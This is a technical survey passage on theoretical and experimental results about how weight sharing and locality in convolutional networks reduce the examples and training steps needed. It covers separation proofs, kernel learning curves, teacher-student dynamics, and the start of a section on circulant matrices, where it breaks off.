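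## Proofs that weight sharing makes learning cheaper, 2017 to 2026

Experiments alone can't establish whether networks without weight sharing would catch up with convolutional ones if given more data or longer training. Since 2017, several groups have settled this question for simplified tasks by proving separation results. A separation result shows that one architecture learns a particular task from few examples, or in few training steps, while another needs many more. The proof requires an upper bound on the number of examples or steps the better architecture needs and a lower bound on the number the worse one needs.

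Both bounds must concern the same task. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that a 2018 attempt by Du and colleagues fell short because its two bounds applied to different classes of tasks. The lower bound must also be restricted to certain training algorithms, such as gradient descent from random initial weights. An unrestricted algorithm could turn a wide enough fully connected network into a convolutional one, by setting the unneeded weights to zero and copying the others across positions, and learn just as fast.

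These results give rates of growth, not exact counts. For large $d$, $O(d)$ means at most a constant times $d$, and $\Omega(d)$ means at least a constant times $d$. A number of examples that is $O(1)$ stays bounded as $d$ grows. A tilde, as in $\tilde O(d)$, means the rate leaves out logarithmic factors.

### An easy term that trains the weights for a hard one

The earliest of these results concerns training time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Weight Sharing is Crucial to Successful Optimization*, considered inputs made of $k$ patches with $d$ numbers each. Their target function applies one weight vector $u_0$ to every patch and squashes each result to a value near $+1$ or $-1$. It then combines these values, $z_1,\dots,z_k$, in one of three ways:

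$$g_{\text{low}}=z_1,\qquad g_{\text{high}}=z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5,\qquad g_{\text{both}}=z_1+z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call $g_{\text{low}}$ a low-frequency function and $g_{\text{high}}$ a high-frequency one. Frequency here means how many of the values the function multiplies together. The function $g_{\text{high}}$ has a high frequency because it changes sign whenever any one of its five inputs does. This frequency is a property of the target function, not the image, so the pattern $u_0$ can consist of broad stripes or pixel-by-pixel detail in either case.

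They compared a network that uses one weight vector for all patches with one that has a separate vector $w_i$ for each patch. They call the second network fully connected, but each of its first-layer units reads only its own patch, so it is locally connected in the sense used here. They trained both networks for 3,000 steps, either on random Gaussian inputs or on 10 by 10 patches of MNIST digits.

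Both networks learned $g_{\text{low}}$ and failed to learn $g_{\text{high}}$. When the target was the sum of the two, the network with sharing soon learned all of it, while the network without sharing learned only the easy term. The difference comes from the gradients. In the hard term, the part of the gradient that could move $w_2$ towards $u_0$ is proportional to a product of four factors, which measure how well the other four units already match the target. With $d=75$, as in the Gaussian experiments, the cosine between a random vector and $u_0$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{75}$, or 0.12. Without sharing, the easy term trains $w_1$ but doesn't change the other vectors, so three small factors remain and the useful gradient for $w_2$ is around a thousandth of its full size or less. With sharing, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same vector, so the easy term moves it towards $u_0$ and all the factors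 grow together.

According to their analysis, the number of steps needed without sharing grows as $d$ to the power of the higher frequency. For $d=75$ and a frequency of 5, that is about 2.4 billion, up to a constant. With sharing, the number grows only polynomially with the frequency. They also proved a gap for a simpler target, in which a cosine replaces the product:

$$p_w(x)=c\,w_1\cdot x_1+\cos\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\cdot x_i\Big).$$

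Without weight sharing, gradient descent from small initial weights has to cross a region where the gradient for $w_2,\dots,w_k$ is exponentially small in $k\lVert u_0\rVert^2$. Sharing makes the loss bowl-shaped, and gradient descent then reduces the distance to $u_0$ by a factor of 1,000 in at most 35 steps.

More data would not close this gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the numbers of examples the two networks need differ only by a factor of $k$, and that their training sets were large enough for both. The proofs assume that the network starts with the correct way to combine the $z_i$, but the experiments gave much the same outcome when it had to learn this too. Sharing did not help with $g_{\text{high}}$ alone. Mori and Weber cite a more general negative result by Kiani and colleagues (2024), who proved that some classes of functions with built-in symmetry, including convolutional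 networks, remain extremely hard to learn for algorithms that rely on averages over the data.

### What symmetries of training cost

The proofs about the number of examples needed rest on a symmetry of gradient descent. If a fully connected network starts with random Gaussian weights, applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs doesn't change the distribution of its predictions, because the initial weights of each first-layer unit are equally likely to point in any direction. This rotation mixes the pixel values with one another rather than turning the picture. A network that learns a task must therefore learn every rotated version of it equally well, including versions that make no sense as images.

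Li and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage with an input of $d$ numbers that are all zero except for one, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that number. Because of the rotation symmetry, the prediction for a new input can depend only on its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the new input's nonzero entry is in a position where no training input had one. All the inner products are then zero and the prediction is no better than chance, so the overall error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network could solve the task with a filter of width one and a sum over positions.

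In their main task, each input consists of $2d$ random Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares. They proved that a fully connected network needs $\Omega(d^2)$ examples, while a small convolutional network needs $O(1)$. The rotated versions of this task include one for every $d$ by $d$ orthogonal matrix, and such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free numbers. Each label gives at most one bit of information about which version is correct, so the number of labels has to grow as $d^2$. For an input the size of a 32 by 32 colour image, $d$ is 1,536 and the matrix has 1,178,880 free numbers.

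They also trained networks on images of this size to decide whether the first colour channel has a larger $\ell_2$ norm than the second. Convolutional networks with ten hidden channels consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The rotation argument covers plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, but not Adam, a popular variant that scales the step for each weight separately. Under Adam, the order of the pixels still makes no difference to a fully connected network. Li and colleagues used this weaker symmetry to prove a smaller gap between fully connected and convolutional networks on another task, distinguishing two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones. In a row of 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to reduce its expected error to 25%. Nine examples are enough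 for the best-fitting convolutional network to learn the rule perfectly with 99% probability.

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separated the effects of locality and sharing, which the results above do not, by adding a locally connected network, which has no weight sharing, to the comparison. Their input consists of $4d$ numbers in adjacent pairs. The target function takes the difference of the two squares in each pair, sums these differences over each half of the input, and multiplies the two sums. They proved that a convolutional network needs only $\tilde O(\log^2 d)$ examples to learn this function. A locally connected network needs $\Omega(d)$, and $\tilde O(d)$ are enough, while a fully connected network needs $\Omega(d^2)$.

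Wang and Wu attribute these differences to how much symmetry the training procedure has under each architecture. A fully connected network has full rotation symmetry, while a locally connected network has a smaller symmetry. For example, swapping the two numbers of just the seventh pair in every image doesn't affect how well the locally connected network learns, because that pair has its own weights. The swap reverses the sign of the pair's contribution to the target. With $2d$ pairs there are $2^{2d}$ such variants of the task, and the network needs on the order of $d$ examples to distinguish them. A shared filter rules out these variants from the start because it applies the same weights to every pair.

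The number of weights differs just as much. Wang and Wu's networks halve the length of the signal at each layer, so an input of 4,096 numbers passes through 12 layers. With one channel per layer, and not counting biases, the convolutional network has 24 weights in these layers and the locally connected one has 8,190. Wang and Wu's upper bounds apply to the network that best fits the training data under a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent may not find that network.

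### A signal in one of k patches

The tasks so far have little in common with recognising an object that can appear anywhere in a picture. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed one that does, and they analysed gradient descent for the upper bounds too. Their image has $k$ patches, each with $d$ pixels, that do not overlap. One fixed but unknown pattern $w^*$ of length 1 appears in a randomly chosen patch $i$, multiplied by the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_j$ of strength $\sigma$ covers the whole image:

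$$x^{(i)}=y\,w^*+\sigma\varepsilon_i,\qquad x^{(j)}=\sigma\varepsilon_j\;\;\text{for } j\neq i.$$

The network has to recover the label. All three architectures have one hidden layer of $k$ units and add up the units' outputs. The convolutional and locally connected networks have one unit for each patch. Each unit outputs zero when its weighted sum lies between $-b$ and $b$, for a threshold $b$.

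As an example, take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels cut into 16 patches of 8 by 8, so that $k=16$ and $d=64$. The last column leaves out $\sigma^2$, constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between its numbers mean anything:

| Network | Examples to reach a fixed small error | For k = 16, d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | $\tilde O(\sigma^2(k+d))$ are enough | 80 |
| Locally connected | at least $\Omega(\sigma^2kd)$ | 1,024 |
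| Locally connected | $\tilde O(\sigma^2k(k+d))$ are enough | 1,280 |
| Fully connected | at least $\Omega(\sigma^2k^2d)$ | 16,384 |

The locally connected network needs more examples because each unit must learn the pattern separately. Among 1,600 training images, the pattern appears in the third patch about 100 times. In the other 1,500, the third unit receives only noise. Estimating a pattern of $d$ numbers under noise of variance $\sigma^2$ takes on the order of $\sigma^2d$ images that contain it, so the whole network needs about $k$ times as many. What the other units learn doesn't help the third, because gradient descent on this network cannot use the fact that the patterns are the same and would do equally well if every patch had a different one. In the convolutional network, all 1,600 images contribute to a single estimate.

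The requirement grows by a further factor of $k$ for the fully connected network. Its architecture doesn't specify where the patches begin and end, so for each of the $k$ positions it has to estimate a pattern of about $kd$ numbers instead of $d$.

For the two architectures with small receptive fields, Lahoti and colleagues proved the upper bounds by analysing two steps of gradient descent. After the first step, each weight vector is only weakly aligned with $w^*$, with a cosine of order $\sqrt{(k+d)/(kd)}$, which is 0.28 in the example. That alignment is enough for the threshold to suppress most patches that contain only noise, so the second step uses much cleaner data and recovers most of the pattern.

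By these rates, sharing saves a factor of at least $kd/(k+d)$, which is 12.8 in the example. This factor is always smaller than both $k$ and $d$, so it would be only about 26 with 1,024 patches of 27 numbers. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra $k$ in the upper bounds is an artefact of their analysis. If they are right, the real saving is closer to $k$.

The theorems describe growth for large $k$ and $d$, and their constants are too loose for an image with 16 patches. For instance, the upper bound for locally connected networks requires at least $80k\ln(kd)$ examples, which is nearly 8,900 here. That theorem and the lower bound for fully connected networks also assume that $\sigma$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithms. In the example this limit is 0.25, which still allows noise twice the typical size of the pattern in a single pixel. A more important limitation for real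 images is that the task has one signal per picture and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

Even so, the argument helps explain why translated training images partly reduced the deficit in Pogodin and colleagues' experiments. If every image appears at all $k$ positions, each unit receives the signal as often as a shared filter would. Mori and Weber report that Waber and colleagues (2026) proved this for a related model, in which weight sharing and data augmentation both divide the number of examples needed by the number of patches.

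### Results that credit locality

In another line of work, locality has the larger effect. It concerns kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new image from its similarity to each training image. The function that measures similarity is the kernel. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression if their filters hardly change during training, which makes their error easier to calculate. It typically falls as a power of the number of examples $n$:

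$$\text{error}\approx C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

A larger exponent $\beta$ means faster learning. For a general function of many pixels, $\beta$ is tiny, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Favero and colleagues (2021) compared kernels with and without locality and translation invariance on targets generated by a convolutional kernel. Mori and Weber summarise the result as showing that locality, not invariance, determines the exponent. Favero (2025) concludes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that infinitely wide convolutional networks can overcome the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, because they adapt to the target's spatial scale.

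According to Mori and Weber, Bietti and colleagues (2021) showed that making a kernel invariant to a symmetry group, the set of transformations that leave the answer unchanged, divides the number of examples needed by a factor that approaches the size of the group. An image of 32 by 32 pixels that wraps round at its edges has 1,024 possible shifts, so the factor approaches 1,024. Mori and Weber found an exact counterpart in training time. When the positions are uncorrelated, training speeds up by a factor equal to the number of positions.

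A better exponent and a constant-factor saving are compatible, because each changes a different part of the learning curve. If invariance makes every example worth $G$ examples, the error becomes $C(Gn)^{-\beta}$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, locality makes the curve steeper and invariance shifts it without changing its slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 0.1 without locality and 0.5 with it, that $G$ is 1,024, and that $C$ is 1 throughout:

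| Properties of the kernel | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Invariance only | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Locality only | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

Invariance halves the error in the first case and divides it by 32 when the kernel is local. The same reduction in the number of examples needed lowers the error more when the learning curve is steeper. The size of this reduction doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows with the number of positions. This may partly explain why Pogodin and colleagues found a larger gap on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

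In Lahoti and colleagues' task, locality also reduces the number of examples needed only by a multiplicative factor, because the network has a limited number of things to learn. Learning a single pattern of $d$ numbers takes on the order of $d$ examples. In the kernel results, the answer can depend on a patch in an almost arbitrary way. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so reducing the inputs from a whole image to one patch lowers the exponent.

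There is also a case in which sharing makes no difference at all. Novak and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, studied networks with infinitely many channels and random weights, and asked which functions such networks favour before they have seen any data. Without pooling, the answer is the same with and without weight sharing. A network with one hidden layer illustrates why. Let $x_p$ be the patch of image $x$ at position $p$, $w$ a random filter and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. If each position has its own independent output weights with an average of zero, all products between different positions cancel on average, and the covariance between the outputs for two images $x$ and $x'$ is

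$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(x')\big]\;\propto\;\sum_p \mathbb{E}_w\big[\phi(w\cdot x_p)\,\phi(w\cdot x'_p)\big].$$

The sum compares only patches at the same position, so sharing filters across positions makes no difference. Pooling adds comparisons between different positions, which can detect a shifted pattern only if both positions use the same filter.

The benefit of invariance in kernel methods therefore depends on a final average or sum over positions. Finite networks differ because their filters change during training. Weight sharing helps Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' network a great deal even without pooling, because what the filter learns in one patch carries over to the others.

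Kernel results do not cover networks whose filters change during training. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) study such networks in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* and also credit locality. They start from the limit that the step size $\eta$ of gradient descent places on the curvature of the loss. For a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, one step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $w$ grows without bound if the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In large networks, the greatest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it hovers around this value, which is called the edge of stability. Liang and colleagues considered all two-layer networks whose curvature stays below the limit, and asked how far their error on new data can differ from their training error.

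The answer depends on how easily a unit can respond to only one training input. Such a unit can memorise that input's label while adding little to the curvature. Normalised images lie roughly on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where a hyperplane can separate almost any point from the rest, and earlier guarantees for fully connected networks become useless. Small patches of the same data lie much closer together, so a unit that responds to one patch generally responds to many others. Liang and colleagues proved that, for patches of $m$ numbers from inputs of $d$ numbers, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6+O(m/d)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. When the patches are very small compared with the image, halving this bound takes about 64 times as many examples.

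The network in their main proof shares its weights, but they describe sharing as inessential and prove a similar result without it, so locality is enough for the guarantee. Sharing could still reduce the error by a constant factor, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on the gap. Locality is also not enough for every dataset. If single patches are easy to cut off from the others, a local network can fit arbitrary labels and remain stable. Liang and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 and found that patches of the usual sizes are tightly concentrated and hard to cut off in this way.

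## How sharing changes the course of training, 2019 to 2026

Most of the proofs above give the total number of examples or steps a network needs to learn a task. Since 2019, several groups have studied the course of training itself, to find out at what stage shared weights help and whether the network still needs them afterwards.

### Lifting the constraints partway through

A convolutional network is a special case of a fully connected network, so at any point in training it can be copied into a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function. D'Ascoli and colleagues used this in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* to remove the convolutional constraints partway through training.

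They trained a network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved snapshots along the way. They converted each snapshot to a fully connected network and trained it for another 100 epochs with every weight free to change. At conversion, the weights outside the old receptive fields were zero and all the copies of a kernel were equal. For comparison, they trained a fully connected network of the same size from ordinary random weights.

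| Network | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Fully connected throughout | 55% to 57.5% (the paper gives both figures) |
| Converted before any training | about 62.5% |
| Converted after about 20 epochs | above the convolutional network |
| Converted near the end | same as the convolutional network |
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% |

The network in the second row was converted before training, when its kernels were still random and it had learned nothing. Its lead of at least five points over the ordinary fully connected network can only come from the initial positions of the zeros and repeated weights. After some 20 epochs under the constraints, the network did slightly better without them. D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraints help mainly early in training, when they steer the network away from solutions that fit the training images but generalise poorly. They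 cite work from the same year by Golatkar and colleagues, who found that weight decay and data augmentation also help mainly early in training.

The converted networks trained at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which complicates the comparison with the convolutional network because lowering the learning rate often raises accuracy by itself. However, the networks converted late had the same reduction and did not gain accuracy. The pattern also held with the Adam optimiser, and with AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100.

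The freed networks stayed close to convolutional. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that the norm of the weights outside the old receptive fields never exceeded 8% of the norm of all the weights, even after the earliest conversions, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. The copies of each kernel also hardly changed, so the network nearly kept its weight sharing even though nothing enforced it. Points on the straight line between the weights of the convolutional network and those of its freed descendant had higher test accuracy than either end, but also higher training loss. Good solutions seem to lie in a region around the convolutional networks, which a fully connected network doesn't reach when its training starts elsewhere.

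In the first layer, the new weights formed silhouettes of objects, as if the layer were comparing the whole image with a template. The silhouettes were clearest after conversion at an intermediate stage. The new weights were useless for classification without the kernels, but the two together did better than the kernels alone, so at least part of the gain came from giving up locality. Because the experiment lifts locality and sharing together, it doesn't show how much each contributed. D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest lifting only the sharing, which would need far less memory and test the effect of sharing more directly.

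### Imposing the symmetry late

Several recent results count against the idea that constraints matter mainly early in training, because networks that started without them and acquired them later did well. *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) relaxes equivariance during training and restores it at the end, and reports better results than training with strict equivariance throughout. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, 2025) starts from a flexible network and tightens the constraints gradually, with similar benefits. Much of this work concerns symmetries other than translation, such as rotations of three-dimensional objects.

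Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, trained a small vision transformer, built to be shift-invariant, on ImageNet photographs. They added a signal to its features that encodes each patch's position, then faded it to zero over the first 320 of 400 epochs. The layers still share their weights, but the signal lets the same weights respond differently in different places. This raised accuracy from 70.6% to 71.1%. A version that kept the signal reached 71.4% on ordinary images but dropped to 70.3% on shifted ones, while the version whose signal faded stayed at 71.1%. These are averages over two runs, and the half-point gain is small but larger than the variation between runs.

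The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if performance depends on how close the network stays to the symmetric solutions. In d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment, accuracy stayed high as long as the freed network remained near the convolutional ones, and fell to the ordinary fully connected level beyond some distance. *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* likewise emphasizes a penalty that keeps the relaxed network close to the equivariant ones. Relaxing the symmetry slightly may help near the start or end of training. Nobody has shown that a network can start far from the symmetric solutions, with fully independent weights, and catch up when the symmetry is imposed late.

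### Why reuse pays more at deeper levels

These experiments start or end with weight sharing. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared a convolutional and a locally connected network throughout training on an artificial language whose structure they knew exactly.

Each sentence starts as a single root symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible symbols. Each level has 24 different symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, and no two symbols share a pair, so a pair always identifies the symbol that produced it. The same rules apply at every position within a level. Both networks predict the last visible symbol from the first 15. They have four layers that merge neighbouring pairs without overlap, matching the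 tree of expansions, and every training step uses 128 new sentences.

The loss fell in four drops as the networks learned to use the final 2, 4, 8 and then all 16 places of the sentence. The first two drops came at nearly the same time with and without sharing. The locally connected network took noticeably longer to reach the third drop, and longer still to reach the fourth.

To make use of a distant pair, a network must discover which six pairs stand for the same hidden symbol. The only clue is that all six have the same statistical relation to the last symbol of the sentence. This relation weakens with every link in the tree between the hidden symbol and the last symbol. If $d$ is the number of links, $v=24$ the number of symbols, $m=6$ the number of pairs per symbol and $f=m/v$ the share of possible pairs that the language uses, the relation stands out from sampling noise once the number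 of sentences is well above

$$n=\frac{v\,m^{d}}{1-f}.$$

The third drop brings places 9 to 12 into use. Without sharing, the network has to learn the meaning of the pair at 9 and 10 from that pair's own relation to the last symbol. The path runs two links up the tree and three down, so $d=5$. With sharing, the network has already learned what pairs mean from places 13 and 14, where the relation is strongest, and the same filter also works at 9 and 10. The network can therefore move on to learning what the whole block from 9 to 12 stands for. That block's hidden symbol is one link up and three down from the last symbol, so $d=4$. For places 1 to 8, $d$ is 7 without sharing and 5 with it.

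| Drop in the loss | New places in use | Sentences, unshared | Sentences, shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 13 and 14 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 1 |
| Third | 9 to 12 | 249,000 | 41,500 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1 to 8 | 8,960,000 | 249,000 | 36 |

The absolute numbers are thresholds that a network has to exceed by some margin, so the ratios are more informative. Sharing saves nothing at the second drop because a network has to learn the pairs from scratch somewhere. Each further level multiplies the saving by $m$, since a shared filter carries over everything learned at the levels below.

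The theory predicts that the reducible part of the loss falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$ with reuse and $n^{-0.39}$ without it. Sharing therefore changes the exponent in this theory, whereas only locality changed it in the kernel results. A kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity and has no intermediate features to learn in one place and reuse in another.

Cagnetta and colleagues also trained transformers on these sentences. The transformers' loss fell at the slower rate, and the locally connected network's later drops had the same shape as the transformer's. Transformers also share weights, so sharing produced the faster rate only in combination with local connections that fit the tree. The language suits convolution unusually well because its blocks never overlap or move. Real images will have less structure that a shared filter can use at the upper levels.

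### A case that can be solved exactly

Mori and Weber take a much simpler task and follow training exactly. One network, the teacher, produces the labels, and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. An input consists of $P$ positions with $D$ numbers, or features, at each. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and a given feature has correlation $c$ between any two positions. The teacher applies one kernel $w$ of size $k_t$ at every position, passes each result through an S-shaped function $g$ and adds up the outcomes:

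$$f^*(x)=\sum_{p=0}^{P-1} g(\lambda_p),\qquad \lambda_p=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_tD}}\sum_{l=0}^{k_t-1} w_l\cdot x_{p+l}.$$

The positions wrap around, and each label may also contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. One student is convolutional, with a single kernel $\hat w$ of size $k_s$. The other is locally connected, with a separate kernel $\hat w^{(p)}$ for each position. Both start from random weights and train on one fresh sample per step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. When $D$ is very large, chance fluctuations average out and a small set of differential equations describes the whole run. Simulations with $D=1000$ already agree with these equations.

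The exact speed-up mentioned earlier, by a factor of $P$, applies to uncorrelated positions, $c=0$. Both students then pass through the same sequence of errors. With four positions, the locally connected student has the same error after 4,000 steps as the convolutional one after 1,000. The reason lies in the two updates. With $r$ for the error on the current sample and $\hat\lambda_p$ for the student's version of $\lambda_p$, one step changes the weights by

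$$\Delta\hat w_l=\frac{\eta\,r}{\sqrt{k_sD}}\sum_{p}g'(\hat\lambda_p)\,x_{p+l}\;\;\text{(shared)},\qquad \Delta\hat w^{(p)}_l=\frac{\eta\,r}{\sqrt{k_sD}}\,g'(\hat\lambda_p)\,x_{p+l}\;\;\text{(unshared)}.$$

The positions are interchangeable, so all $P$ terms in the shared sum have the same average. One step therefore moves the shared kernel, on average, $P$ times as far towards the teacher as it moves any separate kernel.

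Each step also has a random part, which must match too for the speed-up to be exact. The squared length of the shared update contains $P$ products of a position's features with themselves, each about $D$, and $P(P-1)$ products between different positions. If the positions are uncorrelated, the products between them are only of order $\sqrt D$ and become negligible. The squared length is therefore $P$ times that of an unshared update, and $P$ unshared steps accumulate the same amount of random movement. Because one shared step matches $P$ unshared steps in both parts, the result holds even at learning rates where the randomness matters. It gives an exact value for the saving, whereas Lahoti and colleagues could give only bounds for their task.

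### What a kernel that is too wide costs

The same equations give a separate result about locality. A convolutional student needs on the order of $D$ samples to learn the task if its kernel is the same size as the teacher's, and on the order of $D\log D$ if its kernel is wider.

A student kernel wider than the teacher's can hold the teacher's pattern in more than one place. If the teacher's kernel covers one position and the student's covers three, the student can store the pattern at the left, middle or right of its kernel. All three give the same output, because moving the pattern within the kernel changes only which unit detects it, and the final sum doesn't depend on that. Random initial weights are balanced between left and right, except for a chance difference of order $1/\sqrt D$. Gradient descent preserves a perfect balance, so the student first settles on a plateau where the left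 and right versions of the pattern are about equally strong and the error stops falling.

The plateau is unstable. Any imbalance grows as $e^{\kappa\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of samples divided by $D$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The student leaves the plateau when the imbalance has grown from $1/\sqrt D$ to a fixed size, which happens at

$$\alpha\approx\frac{\ln D}{2\kappa}+\text{constant}.$$

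Multiplying by $D$ gives the $D\log D$ samples. The penalty for excess width is modest because going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the logarithm. Mori and Weber found these rates by solving the equations numerically and did not prove them. The plateau also appears when positions are correlated.

### When positions are correlated

Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other, so $c=0$ is the least realistic case. The exact speed-up disappears for positive $c$. In one run with four positions, $c=0.5$ and noiseless labels, the locally connected student learned faster than the convolutional one at the same learning rate.

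With noisy labels, neither student ever matches the teacher perfectly at a constant learning rate, because every new sample pushes the weights about. The error levels off at a floor. For small learning rates $\eta$, and with $T$ for the mean square of the teacher's weights, Mori and Weber derive

$$\varepsilon_{\text{unshared}}=\frac{P\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2T}},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{shared}}=\varepsilon_{\text{unshared}}+\frac{c\,P(P-1)\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{(1+T+cT)(1+T-cT)}}.$$

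With $P=6$, $c=0.5$ and $T=1$, the floor for the separate kernels is $6/(\pi\sqrt3)$, or about 1.10, in units of $\eta\sigma^2$. The shared kernel has an extra term of $15/(\pi\sqrt{3.75})$, or about 2.47, which brings its floor to about 3.57, or 3.2 times the floor for the separate kernels. The two floors are equal at $c=0$, where the extra term vanishes, and increasing $c$ raises only the shared floor. Kernel size affects neither floor.

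The output is a sum over positions, and separate kernels have independent errors in their weights, which partly cancel in that sum. A shared kernel has the same weight errors at every position, so if the inputs at two positions are alike, both responses are off in the same direction and their errors add up. Six independent errors of variance 1 have a sum of variance 6. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance is $6+30\times0.5=21$, or 3.5 times as much. The floors differ by slightly less than this because the S-shaped function dampens the products between positions a little more than the squares.

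This doesn't depend on the particular function. Mori and Weber repeated the comparison in simulations with ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$ that many image networks use, and again the shared floor rose with $c$ while the unshared one stayed flat. The model covers noise in the labels but not in the pixels, so it doesn't explain why Ott and colleagues' unshared network did better when they added pixel noise to the training images.

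### Tuning the learning rate

Using the same learning rate for both students puts the convolutional one at a disadvantage. Its updates are sums over all positions, so the same $\eta$ makes its weights move faster and fluctuate more. Mori and Weber therefore made a second comparison, in which they gave each student the constant learning rate that led to its lowest final error for each training length.

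With $c$ above zero, the locally connected student does better early in training, but the convolutional student eventually overtakes it. This happens later when the correlation is stronger. They found the same pattern when they varied the number of positions, the kernel size, the size of the teacher's weights and the noise.

The unshared student's early lead comes partly from the starting point. Before any training, the outputs of separate random kernels tend to cancel, while one random kernel repeated at correlated positions produces outputs that rise and fall together. With $P=4$, $c=0.5$ and $T=1$, the formulas for the initial error give 4.60 without sharing and 6.53 with it. The convolutional student has to make up this difference first. Mori and Weber derive an approximate boundary at

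$$c^*\approx c_0\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the number of samples divided by $D$ and $c_0$ is a constant. For four positions, kernels of size one, $T=1$ and $\sigma=1$, their expression gives $c_0\approx0.24$. At $c=0.5$, the convolutional student should therefore take the lead after about two samples per feature, or some 2,000 samples if $D$ is 1,000. The derivation assumes very short training, but the boundary that they computed numerically stays close to this line.

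The convolutional student does better late in training despite its higher floor because the floor is proportional to the learning rate, and its best learning rate is lower than that of the student with separate kernels at every training length. It can use a lower rate because it learns faster at small learning rates. In the example with $P=6$, dividing its learning rate by 3.2 lowers its floor to that of the separate kernels. For kernels of size one, the equations imply that near the solution the shared kernel converges at least six times as fast as the separate ones at equal learning rates, so it would still be nearly twice as fast at the reduced rate.

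In this model, then, sharing helps late in training, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues found that it helps early. The findings are compatible because "early" refers to different things. D'Ascoli and colleagues removed the constraints partway through a run, when the network's kernels were already good and equal. Mori and Weber's locally connected student starts with unrelated random kernels and trains each one separately to the end. It leads early, when all the students have learned very little.

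It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. The Gaussian inputs contain no edges or objects, and every pair of parts is equally correlated, whereas in a photograph the correlation weakens with distance. The teacher is itself convolutional, so sharing fits the task by design. The students predict a number rather than a class. Their learning rates stay constant, although in practice people usually lower them during training, which would also lower the floor. Each sample appears only once, so neither student can overfit. This simplification may matter least for comparison with the earlier experiments, because Ott and colleagues' unshared network lagged behind on its own translated training images, where overfitting could not have been the cause.

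## Why shared weights tie a network to frequencies: the theory of 2018

Weight sharing reduces the number of examples and training steps a network needs, and it also gives a special role to sinusoids, the smooth waves into which the Fourier transform decomposes a signal. Two papers from 2018 use this role to derive results, one about the solution that training reaches and the other about the inputs that disturb a network most. Both start from a short piece of linear algebra.

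### Sinusoids keep their frequency in a shared layer

Take a row of $N$ pixels and join its ends, so that the last pixel is a neighbour of the first. A layer with shared weights computes $z_n=\sum_a w_a x_{n-a}$, where the index $n-a$ wraps round. Its matrix is circulant: each row is the row above moved one place to the right, and whatever drops off at the right end returns at the left. Now let the input be a wave with $u$ cycles, $x_n=e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}un/N}$, whose real part is a cosine and whose imaginary part is a sine. The output is

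$$z_n=\sum_a w_a\,e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}u(n-a)/N}=\Big(\sum_a w_a\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}ua/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}un/N}.$$

The bracket does not depend on $n$, so the output is the same wave multiplied by a single number. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, and the number is its eigenvalue, which is also the kernel's Fourier coefficient at frequency $u$. The eigenvalue's magnitude determines how much the layer strengthens or weakens the wave, and its angle determines how far the wave shifts sideways.

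Four pixels are enough to see what happens without sharing. The matrix on the left applies the kernel 1, 2, 1 at every position. The one on the right has the same zeros, but its first unit has weights twice as large:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
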